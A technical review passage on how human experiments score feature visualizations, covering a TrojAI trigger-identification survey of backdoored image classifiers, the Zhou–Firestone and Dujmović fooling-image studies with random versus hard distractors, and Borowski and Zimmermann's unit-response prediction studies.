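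RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, is a new version of RFLA-Gen, the 2023 method that retrains an image generator. Like FEUD, it penalizes patches that resemble the target class. It also compares the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's to find where they differ. The team trained the generator several times and kept the patches that worked best on the trojaned network.

### Survey scores and guesses

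This table combines the official ranking with FEUD's twelve individual scores, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues published later in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). FEUD's average is calculated from those scores. RFLA-Gen2 set a new record, so it must have scored above 49%, and the entries ranked below FEUD can't have scored higher than FEUD. Hieu Minh Nguyen used SNAFUE for the second challenge only, and its score comes from the original survey. Wrong guesses are in italics.

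| Entry | Place in the survey | Average score | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1st | Above 49% | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | 2nd | 45% | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | 3rd | At most 45% | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | 4th | At most 45% | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
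| SNAFUE | (not entered) | 39% in 2023 | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

Only one of the four entries beat the old record. FEUD's 45% is also slightly below the 47% that RFLA-Perturb scored on its own in 2023. The style triggers remained as hard as before. FEUD averaged 59% on the patches and 63% on the natural objects, but 12.5% on the styles, which is chance level.

RFLA-Gen2 came first in the survey and identified all four secret triggers. TextCAVs also identified all four but came third in the survey, behind FEUD, which missed one.

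Survey participants saw a fixed set of images or words and knew nothing about the target class, whereas entrants to the second challenge knew the class and the method, and could discard a poor lead and try again. Nicolson and colleagues take their four correct guesses as a sign that TextCAVs is suited to this kind of interactive debugging. They also tested it on a chest X-ray classifier trained on deliberately skewed data, in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a tube, pacemaker or similar device. Of the 50 sentences to which the "collapsed lung" output was most sensitive, 44 concerned such devices. Even for a classifier trained on the normal data, 13 of the 50 did, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which of those sentences matter.

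The triggers also differed, since all four secret ones were natural objects, while two thirds of the survey was about patches and styles. A language model that lists words similar to everyday classes will readily produce "spoon" and "carrot", but seems less likely to produce "elephant skin". This difference alone could explain why TextCAVs did better in the second challenge.

Luck matters much less when there is no list of options. A person who guesses each of the four triggers at random from a hundred everyday objects has about a 4% chance of getting at least one right and a one in 100 million chance of getting them all. But someone has to decide which near misses to accept. The organizers accepted "flowerpot" for the potted plant but not "Christmas tree". If survey participants had been shown Tagade and Rumbelow's images with "potted plant" among the options, many who saw a Christmas tree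 would presumably have picked "potted plant" and been marked correct.

SNAFUE's results suggest how much a list of options can help. In the original survey it scored 77% on the natural objects, but it led Nguyen to only one of the four secret ones. He answered "boxing gloves" when the target class was "punching bag". The two are obviously associated, and a list of eight options without boxing gloves would have forced him to reconsider. The gap may also reflect the lower reliability of the secret triggers, which produced the wrong label in 29% of test pictures on average, compared with 37% for the four published natural objects, and the fact that Nguyen was only one person.

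The two entries that named every trigger were also the two that compared the trojaned network with a clean one. A clean network was easy to get because the organizers had made the trojaned one by further training a standard, publicly available classifier. An engineer who receives a suspicious network from a stranger may have nothing to compare it with. The advantage of the comparison may be small, though, since FEUD and Prototype Generation each missed only one trigger without it.

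### Entrants knew the answers

Entrants to the first challenge could look up the twelve triggers while developing their methods. A team could see that its images for the cicada fault did not look like forks, change a setting and try again. UNIST (2024), the winning team's university, attributes the victory partly to careful adjustment of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose by hand. FEUD's images came from several settings of the diffusion model. None of this broke the rules, and checking the code can't reveal how a team chose its settings. The original survey's designers could also have adjusted their own methods this way.

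A team can raise its score considerably by choosing among settings. Suppose it tries five settings whose true survey averages are normally distributed around 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the team can tell by eye which setting is best, it will submit images that average about 51%, enough to beat the record. The improvement would be real for these twelve triggers but might not carry over to others.

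The secret triggers help check for this because nobody could tune a method to them. RFLA-Gen2's developers identified all four, which suggests that the method works beyond the published twelve. FEUD also shows no sign of a drop. Participants mostly recognized three of its four published natural objects, and its developers named three of the four secret ones. However, these samples are very small, and the developers made the guesses themselves. To learn whether the survey scores carry over to the secret triggers, the organizers could have shown each entry's images for them to another 100 participants before announcing the answers.

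### Captions turn the question into word matching

On the natural-object questions, the options were words, so a participant who sees the caption "fork" only has to find that word in the list, without judging a resemblance. Nearly everyone should get such a question right, while a caption that names something else doesn't help and may mislead. A captioning method's average score therefore mostly reflects how many triggers it named, whereas a vague image can still lead 30% or 40% of participants to the right answer. On the patch and style questions, participants still had to connect the caption to the right picture.

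A tool that outputs the right word is useful, and its developers have no reason to replace the word with an image. But a ranking that places a word-based tool such as TextCAVs between two image methods compares scores that measure different things.

FEUD produced images and captions, and Moore and Shriver published the captions with their code. The table shows shortened versions of the captions and the share of participants who chose correctly.

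| Trigger | FEUD's caption | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Fork | Fork on a plate with a fork | 85% |
| Smiley emoji | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |
| Green star | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Jellybeans | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Strawberry | Piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
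| Jaguar | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Wood grain | Many birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Apple | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% |

The first six captions name the trigger or come very close to it, and those questions average 78%, compared with 12% for the other six. Participants may have read the captions, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether they saw them. Correct captions could also have raised scores without being seen, because the diffusion model used the captions and would have made better images from correct ones. The green star result suggests that people relied on the images, because the score should have been above 45% if they had read such a plain caption. Testing three separate groups with the images alone, the captions alone, and both together would separate the two effects.

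TextCAVs and FEUD both depend on CLIP, which becomes a problem when CLIP also takes the test in place of people.

### Easy to recognize, faithful to the network, or both

Prototype Generation came last in the survey. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that stronger constraints could make features easier to recognize, but they argue that strong constraints can also introduce plausible details that have little to do with what the network has learned. They preferred weak constraints, aiming to make images that activate the network's layers in a more natural way. If their argument is right, a survey that scores images on how recognizable they are will favour methods that add such details.

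FEUD does the opposite. Reese and colleagues explain that recovered triggers often lack identifiable features, and that they use the diffusion model to produce a more natural version. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Moore describes FEUD's "real magic" as producing an image that a human analyst would recognize, though Shriver calls the work "very experimental". FEUD doesn't use the trojaned network after the first stage, so it doesn't ensure that the redrawn picture still causes the wrong label. RFLA-Gen2 also uses a generator to make recognizable pictures, but it tests the finished patches on the network.

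A good reply to Tagade and Rumbelow is that a diffusion model can draw a stapler as easily as a fork. If it draws a fork for the cicada fault and a clownfish for the albatross fault, information about those triggers must have reached it, either from the network or from a developer who knew the answers. Without that information, realism doesn't help participants identify the trigger. FEUD's caption for the jaguar trigger describes a dog, and the target class is a breed of dog, so the method probably recovered the class instead of the fault, and only 13% of participants chose the jaguar.

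The reply holds for the trigger's identity, but not for the rest of the picture. FEUD's caption for the fork includes a plate. This did no harm in the survey because "plate" was not an option. An engineer investigating an unknown fault would have to find out whether the plate mattered, for instance by pasting a fork and a plate separately into ordinary photographs and counting the wrong labels each one causes.

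Weak constraints also carry a risk. *DISTIL*, a later method for reconstructing triggers, restricts its search because searching over all possible pixels may return only an adversarial perturbation, which flips the label but isn't the planted trigger. Such a perturbation would be faithful to the network, which does respond to it, but it wouldn't help anyone find the fork.

### Uses since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested new visualizations with this survey. Reese and colleagues discuss it in the January 2026 final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, but they repeat the scores FEUD received in the 2024 competition. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a related contest, held at SaTML in 2025, but entrants had to identify hidden triggers in models that forecast time series, so the contest adds no evidence about what people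 recognize in pictures.

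## The same images with easy and hard distractors

The trojan surveys varied the images but kept each question's list of options fixed, so they can't show how much the list contributes to a score. In 2020, three psychologists at the University of Bristol changed the wrong answers offered for the same images, as part of a dispute over whether people can interpret the strange pictures that fool image classifiers.

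### Fooling images

A fooling image doesn't look like any familiar object, but a network labels it with high confidence. The best-known examples come from a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who produced them with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm randomly changes many pictures, keeps the ones that the network most confidently assigns to a chosen class, and repeats the process with those. Some of the resulting images have regular, repeating shapes and look like abstract designs, while others look like television static.

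Fooling images are made much like feature visualizations. Someone who visualizes the output for "volcano" is also searching for a picture that raises the network's response to that class. The main difference is that makers of visualizations also add constraints to keep the picture legible. Surveys about fooling images therefore give some idea of what people can get from such pictures without those constraints. These surveys also need no planted fault, because the right answer is the label that the network gave.

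Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments, most with 200 participants, on images designed to make networks err. Four used 48 of the regular fooling images, which the influential early classifier AlexNet had labelled as objects such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". In most versions, the instructions described a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants had to guess which answer the machine had given.

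In the easiest version, each picture appeared above two labels, the network's own and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 pictures. Participants chose the network's label 74% of the time (chance is 50%) and preferred it on 45 of the 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone published an average only for this version of the fooling-image task. The other averages below come from Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), who reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

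Zhou and Firestone point out that colour alone might explain the 74% agreement, since people may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob because bagels are that colour. They therefore ran another version that replaced the random label with the network's second choice. For the blob this was "pretzel", and pretzels are also golden and curved. Agreement fell to 62%, still above chance, and they concluded that people can pick up on "deeper features" of the images.

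Two more groups saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, while the other was told nothing about a machine and answered the question "What is this?" Both groups agreed with the network about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, so trying to think like a machine made little or no difference.

For the television static, eight images stayed on the screen while labels appeared one at a time, each with five photographs of the thing it named, such as robins. Participants picked the image that best fitted each label and agreed with the network 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. They did better as the session went on. Zhou and Firestone attribute this to practice, though participants could also have been ruling out images they had already used.

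| Task | Options | Chance | Average agreement | After correction for guessing | Participants reported as above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 2 | 50% | 74% | 48% | 98% |
| Network's first or second choice | 2 | 50% | 62% | 23% | 91% |
| Guess the machine's label | 48 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 88% |
| "What is this?" | 48 | 2% | 10% | 8% | 90% |
| Match static to a label | 8 | 12.5% | 29% | 19% | 81% |

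The other three experiments used altered pictures of recognizable things (handwritten digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects), which have less in common with feature visualizations. Agreement was above chance in those as well.

### Ninety per cent of participants, ten per cent of answers

The last column of the table looks far more impressive than the averages, and critics objected to it first. The Bristol group first replied in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), a conference paper whose title contradicts Zhou and Firestone's. Their 2020 paper is milder and explains how the two columns are consistent.

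With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, and half of those with exactly one. A participant with two matches therefore counted as much as one with 48. Dujmović and colleagues found that none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on half of the pictures.

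They also calculated what would happen if participants guessed at random. About 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the count would be 26% plus half of 37%, or 45%. If everyone instead had a 10% chance of matching the network on each picture, the average would be 4.8 matches out of 48, and the same count would give about 98%. A small advantage on each of 48 questions is therefore enough to put nearly everyone above chance. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are lower, presumably because some participants did much worse than others.

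eLife published the reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues together with their replies. Firestone was one of the reviewers, and one set of comments, written from the standpoint of the 2019 paper's authors, defends the count with an analogy. If 95% of the people on a diet lost weight, that doesn't show how much they lost, but it does refute a claim that the diet is totally ineffective. Nguyen and his co-authors had described fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and according to this reviewer, the 2019 paper set out to refute that. The reviewer also notes that 88% is slightly more impressive than it looks, because the chance level is 45%, not the 50% most readers would assume.

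This is a good defence of the count as a test of whether people see anything at all. Dujmović and colleagues accept this in their reply and withdraw the phrase "statistically unsound". But they point out that Nguyen and colleagues claimed only that such images can be made, and had themselves noted that some become recognizable once a person knows the label. They also object to phrases such as "surprisingly universal agreement", which readers could easily take to mean that nearly everyone gave the network's answer. The count is a poor guide to how much people can learn from an image, which is what matters when comparing visualization methods. It would give almost the same result for a method whose images people read correctly 10% of the time and one whose images they read correctly every time.

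### What the average leaves out

An average agreement of about 10% could mean a slight resemblance in all 48 pictures or a perfect likeness in four. If everyone recognizes four pictures and guesses evenly on the other 44, the expected number of matches is 4 + 44/48, or 4.9, and the average agreement is 10.2%.

The data lie between these two extremes. Dujmović and colleagues found that the pictures varied widely. A small group, including a "chainlink fence", simply looked like the thing in the label. Another group had some suitable features, such as the repeating rectangles in the picture labelled "computer keyboard". They reported agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone counted only nine pictures below chance in the "What is this?" version, so some of the 21 must have been slightly above chance, but not by a statistically significant margin.

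The network's label was the most popular answer for a quarter of the pictures in one of the 48-label experiments and for about a fifth in the other. On average, it ranked ninth or tenth out of 48. Zhou and Firestone used a more generous measure, reporting that the label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures. These figures are compatible because the network's label was a reasonable answer for many pictures, though people often preferred another, and it ranked far lower for some.

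### Ten pictures and two sets of distractors

In the experiment most directly relevant to the trojan survey, Dujmović and colleagues changed only the wrong answers. They drew ten of the 48 pictures at random and checked that none was as obvious as the chain-link fence and that the selection was not biased towards low agreement. In the earlier 48-label experiment, participants had agreed with the network on these ten pictures 7.9% of the time, not significantly different from the 10% for the full set.

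Each participant saw the ten pictures one at a time and clicked on one of four labels underneath. One label was always the network's. For 100 people, the three distractors came at random from the labels of the other pictures. For another 100, the researchers hand-picked three labels that seemed to share some visible feature with the picture. They took these from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train the network. They avoided labels close in meaning to the right answer, so the "baseball" picture could have "parallel bars" as a distractor but not "basketball".

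| Distractors | Chance | Average agreement | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 25% | 49.8% | 33% |
| Chosen to share visible features | 25% | 28.5% | 5% |

The pictures and the number of options were the same for both lists. If a visualization method had produced the pictures, it would have looked moderately successful with the easy distractors and nearly useless with the hard ones. The 28.5% score is still significantly above chance, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 31%, or 2% to 8% after the correction.

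One of the ten pictures contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". The hard list for it was:

lighter, missile, table lamp, volcano

Each of these can produce a glowing orange shape. An easy list might have been baseball, computer keyboard, penguin and volcano. A participant who notices only the orange curve will probably choose "volcano" from the easy list but has to guess on the hard one. Suppose the orange curve makes a suitable label four times as attractive as an unsuitable one. Under the ratio rule, the share choosing "volcano" is then 4/(4 + 3), or 57%, on the easy list and 4/(4 + 12), or 25%, on the hard one. The correction for guessing reduces these to 43% and zero.

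A picture can get that zero and still be informative. Suppose only these four of the 1,000 ImageNet labels suit an orange curve. The picture then lets the participant rule out the other 996, but it scores the same as a blank screen when the list contains only those four.

Under the same rule, the real average of 49.8% with three random distractors means that the network's label was about three times as attractive as a random one. With the hard distractors, the ratio was only about 1.2. A ratio of three also fits the earlier experiments fairly well. It predicts 75% agreement with one random distractor, where Zhou and Firestone measured 74%, and 6% with 47 distractors, where they measured 10%. The 6% is probably too low because people keep choosing the network's label for pictures like the chain-link fence, however long the list is. The ten pictures chosen in Bristol included nothing so obvious,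 and the measured agreement of 7.9% was closer to the prediction.

People probably did quite well on a few pictures even with the hard distractors, and on others most of them settled on a distractor, so the 28.5% doesn't mean that they were choosing more or less at random. If every picture had the same 28.5% chance of a match, participants' scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The published figure is 11.7. A narrower spread like this arises when some pictures have match rates well above the average and others have rates well below it. If answers to different pictures are independent, the rates for the ten pictures must have had a standard deviation of roughly 26 points. Dujmović and colleagues also found that participants matched each other's answers more often than they matched the network's, which agrees with this pattern.

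### A different picture of the same class

The choice of image can matter as much as the choice of distractors. Nguyen and colleagues produced five fooling images for each class, and Zhou and Firestone used one of them. If people and the network share an idea of what a penguin looks like, all five penguin images should do about equally well.

To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people all five pictures for each of their ten classes and asked which looked most and least like the class. Two new groups of 100 then answered questions about the "best-case" and "worst-case" pictures respectively, this time with only random distractors. Agreement was well above 25% for the best-case pictures and significantly below it for the worst-case ones, although the network was equally confident about both.

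A score below chance with random distractors means the picture suits arbitrary labels better than its own. The researchers give "tile roof" as an example. One picture of that class had 75% agreement in the experiment with random distractors, and a different picture had about 17%. Under the ratio rule, the label was nine times as attractive as a random one for the first picture and about 0.6 times as attractive for the second.

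In the first version of this experiment, the researchers picked the best and worst pictures themselves, but they switched to the poll of 100 people after reviewers objected. One reviewer also argued that anyone who deliberately looks for illegible pictures can expect to find some, and that Zhou and Firestone had avoided this bias by using the pictures displayed in Nguyen's paper. That is only partly reassuring, since those pictures may not be typical either. Dujmović and colleagues reply that they were testing whether agreement on a class survives a change of picture, which it didn't, rather than estimating how many fooling images are legible.

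The equal confidence is the most useful part of this result for feature visualization, because the trojan survey chose its images by how well they worked on the network. People in the Bristol experiment could easily tell the best-case pictures from the worst-case ones, but the network's confidence could not have been used to separate them. Choosing images by their effect on the network therefore leaves their legibility largely to chance, and if a study scores only one image per unit, its results may reflect which image happened to come up.

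### Digits, static and pictures that fool many networks

Dujmović and colleagues then compared four kinds of fooling image, using a fixed list of ten labels, so chance agreement was 10%. Half of the images fooled a network trained on ImageNet, and half fooled one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Agreement was about 26% on the ImageNet images. On the digit images, it was 13.5% for those with regular shapes and 10.4% for those that looked like noise.

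The 13.5% agreement is statistically above chance, but the images may not have contributed to it. Dujmović and colleagues explain in their reply to the reviewers that participants favored certain digits. They chose 0 for 16.8% of the regular pictures and 1 for 14.3%, so pictures with those answers got extra matches whatever they looked like. Allowing for this preference left 16 of the 20 pictures, and agreement on those was 10.2%. A baseline with uninformative images would have shown the preference directly.

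The wording of an option may also change the score for the same image. One of the ImageNet labels in this experiment was "lesser panda", and few people chose it. A reviewer suggested that participants didn't know the name and predicted that they would have picked the animal's other name, "red panda", because the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues doubted that the name was the problem, but added that if the word "red" did raise the score, it would support their view that people match colours.

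Another experiment used new fooling images, made by starting from random pixels and adjusting them along the gradient until the network was more than 99% confident. This is essentially the usual recipe for visualizing a class output, without the penalty for illegibility. Participants saw three such images with five photographs of an object and had to say which image contained that object. They scored at chance, and no image did significantly better. An image can therefore have an almost maximal effect on a network's answer even though people can't recognize the object in it, which is good evidence that visualizations need some constraint beyond the network's response.

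Zhou and Firestone explain such failures by suggesting that people's eyes may be too weak to see what the network receives pixel by pixel. The reviewer who defends their paper says they would apply this explanation to the new static images, and cites *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). In that study, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and altered photographs to fool them. The changes also influenced people who saw the pictures very briefly. For example, people were slightly more likely to take a cat for a dog when the picture had been altered to make the networks do so. Dujmović and colleagues consider this effect small, and argue that weak eyesight can't be the main reason for illegibility, since the same algorithm produced both legible and illegible pictures. The reviewer accepts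 that argument for the pictures with regular shapes but not for static, and none of the experiments settles the disagreement.

The final experiment addressed the objection that fooling images may exploit a quirk of one network. The researchers selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks confidently gave the same label. Again, 100 people saw random distractors and 100 saw hard ones. Agreement was above 25% with the random distractors and below it with the hard ones, so the distractors' effect was not limited to the first ten pictures or to AlexNet.

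This time the researchers chose ImageNet labels as hard distractors using a poll in which twenty people each suggested three names for every picture. This method is more objective than picking labels by eye, but it nearly guarantees a low score. If people don't spontaneously call a picture a volcano, most respondents will probably choose a distractor based on what people do call it.

### Guesswork or partial information

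Dujmović and colleagues conclude that participants were making educated guesses. The network assigned the orange curve to "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, even though "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" were among its 1,000 labels. If people saw in the picture whatever the network responds to, those three labels shouldn't have misled them either. The fall to 28.5% suggests that they had only a colour or a shape to go on, and that this was enough to pick the right label when the distractors were random.

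They criticize Zhou and Firestone's test against the network's second choice on the same grounds. When a network puts more than 99% of its confidence in one label, its second choice gets less than 1% and need not look plausible to a person. "Pretzel" is a hard alternative to "bagel", but other second choices might be easy to reject. The 62% in that test therefore doesn't establish that people saw deeper features.

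The strongest objection in the published reviews is that the Bristol experiment was close to "double-dipping". The researchers could see which labels suited each picture, put those labels on the list, and then found that other people also thought they were suitable. On this view, the low score reflects how skillfully the researchers chose the distractors, and the pictures could still contain plenty of information. Dujmović and colleagues concede the danger and say that they avoided distractors related in meaning to the answer to reduce it. They say they don't claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose among all 1,000 labels. They do stand by the size of the drop, which shows that the pictures didn't lead people to a single category.

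That more limited conclusion seems right. People would hardly choose "table lamp" more often than "volcano" for an ordinary photograph of a volcano, so images that get such answers must lack something that photographs have. But we can't conclude from the drop that the likeness was accidental. A blurred photograph of a volcano contains real information about volcanoes, and it might also score 50% against random distractors and 28% against labels chosen to suit an orange smudge. Researchers could check this by blurring photographs until they score the same as the fooling images on the easy lists, then choosing hard distractors for both in the same way. If the photographs scored much higher on the hard lists, the case for mere guesswork would be much stronger.

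Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defends the use of fixed lists on more general grounds. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a creature knows (competence) and what it manages to show (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Similarly, people and networks may answer differently only because they face different restrictions. A network has to pick one of its labels and can't answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". Firestone thinks a fair comparison can put people under the same restriction.

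This is a sound reason to give people a list, but not to fill it with random distractors. The network chose among 1,000 labels, including every hard one, so a person with three arbitrary alternatives has a much easier task. Firestone's article cites the Bristol paper without discussing it, so the published reviews contain the more direct exchange.

The two sides also want to know whether human vision works like a network's, but a visualization survey doesn't need to settle that. An image can inform people about a unit even if they see it differently from the network. If everyone who sees an orange curve concludes that the unit responds to glowing orange things, and it does, they have learned something true. It would be a mistake, though, to report this as recognition of a volcano.

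### Choosing distractors to suit the question

Each rule for choosing distractors makes the score an answer to a different question.

| Distractors | Question the score answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Does the image suit the right answer better than an arbitrary one? | A shared colour may be enough |
| The network's second choice | Can people separate two labels that the network ranks highest? | The label may look implausible to people |
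| Every label in the set | Can people find the answer when nobody has picked the distractors? | People may not read a long list |
| Labels that suit the image | Does the image single out the answer from other things it resembles? | Partial information can score zero |
| Things similar to the right answer | Does the image identify the answer and not just its general kind? | Difficulty varies from one answer to the next |

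Random distractors suit an early test of a new method, when researchers want to know whether its images carry any information. The test is easy, so failing it is informative but passing it shows little. Distractors chosen to suit the image put participants closer to the position of an engineer with an unknown fault, who has no list and would have to consider lighters and table lamps as well as volcanoes. They are less useful for comparing methods because each image needs its own list, and a difference in scores may arise because someone found better distractors for one method.

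The trojan survey used the rule in the last row, with distractors similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Researchers can write such a list before seeing any images and use it for every method, which avoids the double-dipping objection. The list may still omit things that a particular image resembles.

A survey could pair the same images with two lists of distractors, one chosen at random and one chosen to be similar to the right answer, and give each list to a separate group of participants. If an image scores well with both lists, people can probably identify the trigger from it. If it scores well only with the random list, it conveys something more general, such as a colour or a kind of object. Each list would need its own baseline, measured with uninformative images.

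## Asking which image a unit responds to

The trojan survey and the fooling-image experiments both depended on a list of options that someone had to draw up, and changing the list could change the score. Asking people which of two query images a unit responds to more strongly requires no such list. The unit's responses determine the right answer, so nobody has to decide what the unit "means", but researchers still have to choose the image that serves as the wrong answer.

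### Two different photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to measure how well people can predict the responses of a network's middle-layer units. They studied the image classifier Inception V1 and made their synthetic images with a popular method that Chris Olah and two co-authors published in 2017, which adjusts the image as a sum of waves. Each unit was a channel, and its response was the average over the whole picture. The first experiment covered 45 units. They drew 36 at random from all nine blocks of the network and picked the other nine by hand because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

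All ten participants knew something about such networks. They sat in a darkened room and answered under three conditions: with synthetic references, with natural references (the ImageNet photographs to which the unit responded most and least strongly), and with no references. In the first two conditions, they saw nine images that produced strong responses and nine that produced weak ones. After each answer, they learned whether it was right.

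Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, they were close to the chance level of 50%. When they were right, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural images only as a simple baseline, and were surprised that the synthetic images didn't beat it.

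Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the results for both kinds of reference. Hand-picked examples in publications therefore seem less misleading than critics had feared, at least on this measure. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, experts did not do significantly better than laypeople.

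The 82% for synthetic images was less stable across experiments than the 92% for natural ones. In the second experiment, which also used nine strong and nine weak references, people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 people and a subset of the units, and measured 65% and 84%. Natural images led to higher scores every time. The 82% is the highest of the three scores for synthetic images, 17 percentage points above the lowest.

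### How far apart the query images are

Borowski and colleagues chose the query images by ranking 50,000 photographs by the unit's response. The weaker query image came from the bottom 20. Because of a small bug, the stronger one came from ranks 91 to 110, which is still within the top 0.25%. They measured responses before the network sets negative values to zero, so the weakest photographs push the unit's response far below zero rather than merely failing to activate it, and they can have a distinct look of their own. For one unit in an early layer, the strong and weak images differed in whether their stripes were horizontal or vertical.

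Thurstone's theory, in which people pick the option that makes the strongest impression at that moment, gives an idea of what such extreme choices do to the score. If the impressions vary along a bell curve, the share of correct answers is

p = Φ(d)

where d is the difference between the two average impressions, divided by the standard deviation of the random variation in that difference. Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below d. A score of 92% corresponds to a d of 1.41, and 82% to a d of 0.92.

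Suppose the average impression rises in proportion to the unit's response. If the researchers choose query images whose responses are half as far apart, d also halves, and the scores fall to 76% and 68%. At a quarter of the original distance, the scores are 64% and 59%, and the lead of the natural images has shrunk from ten points to five, so a study needs many more answers to detect it. The scores fall even though the references, and whatever people learned from them, stay the same.

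Real impressions are unlikely to follow the unit's response so closely, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Borowski and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to less extreme query images, and they planned to test pairs with more similar responses. This matters because most photographs lie between the extremes. A person who can tell the most activating of 50,000 photographs from the least activating may not be able to tell which of two ordinary street scenes would activate the unit more.

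### One photograph, covered in two places

Defenders of synthetic images respond to the 92% result by arguing that photographs don't separate features that occur together. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always contain dogs' faces, so a viewer can't tell from them which of the two the unit responds to. A synthetic image is supposed to isolate the feature that causes the response. If it does, a person who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when only the dog's eyes are covered.

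Zimmermann and colleagues tested this prediction. They took a photograph to which the unit responded very strongly and covered about 16% of it with a plain square. They tried every position for the square and used the versions with the highest and lowest responses as the query images. Participants had to say which version a machine would favour.

The experiment covered 18 of the units from the earlier study. Each participant worked online under one of five conditions, with 50 people in each:

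- nine synthetic images, made with the 2017 method
- nine natural photographs that activate the unit strongly
- five natural photographs and four synthetic images
- nine natural photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit
- no references

With synthetic references, people chose correctly 67% of the time (the paper's abstract has 68%). They scored between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. People learned something about the unit from the synthetic images, but no more than from ordinary photographs, even though the task was designed around the synthetic images' supposed strength.

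Two of the researchers answered every question themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the low scores. The task may have a low ceiling, since even the blurred photographs, which practically show where the feature is, didn't raise the score. A square of fixed size can also miss part of the feature or leave some of it visible in both versions. Scores tended to rise with the difference between the two responses, as they should if the choice of query images sets the difficulty.

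### How people beat 50% with no explanation

The synthetic images raise accuracy by about seven percentage points, from 60% in the no-reference condition to 67%. Without that condition, a reader would compare the 67% with the chance level of 50% and attribute a gain of 17 points to the images. The baseline also affects the correction for guessing, which reduces a score of 67% to about 18% if it uses the measured 60% and to 34% if it uses the chance level.

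People can reach 60% because they know roughly what image classifiers do. A network that learned to recognize objects probably responds more to a bird than to the sky behind it, so the version that leaves the bird visible is a good guess. Zimmermann and colleagues tested some simple rules on the same questions. Always choosing the version that hides less of the main object scores 63%, as does always choosing the version whose square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People who had studied nine reference images for each unit scored at most about four percentage points higher than either rule scores without them.

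Participants may have kept using such rules even when they had references. Their answers agreed most with the rule of picking the version whose covered part is less eye-catching, according to a model that predicts where people look. The agreement was only moderate, so they weren't following only that rule.

The rules help little with two different photographs, since each is likely to have an uncovered object in the middle. This is presumably why people without references scored close to 50% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. People could still guess correctly from some pairs, for instance if one photograph showed a dog and the other an empty wall, and only a no-reference condition can show whether this happens often.

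Even the condition without references isn't a perfect baseline. In the experiment with covered photographs, people with references had up to five attempts to answer every question in a practice block correctly before they could continue. People without references did not have to pass, because their practice questions had no obvious answers. The groups with references may therefore have contained a larger share of able or patient people, which could account for some of the seven points. People without references may also use rules of thumb that they would drop if they had references, even uninformative ones. A group with uninformative references would therefore be a closer match.

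### MACO and units with names

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used covered photographs to test MACO, their visualization method that fixes the strength of each frequency in the image. In a pilot study with 42 people, they placed the covering squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. Participants who saw no references were right 83% of the time, so visualizations could have raised accuracy by at most 17 percentage points. The answer was often obvious because the square that left the unit's response highest was on the background.

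The main study kept the square that lowers the response most, but moved the other one to cover either an object of a different class or another part of the same object. Participants therefore had to know which object, or which part of it, mattered for the unit's response. This makes the wrong answer more plausible, much as a hard distractor does, and makes the scores depend on which object or part is covered.

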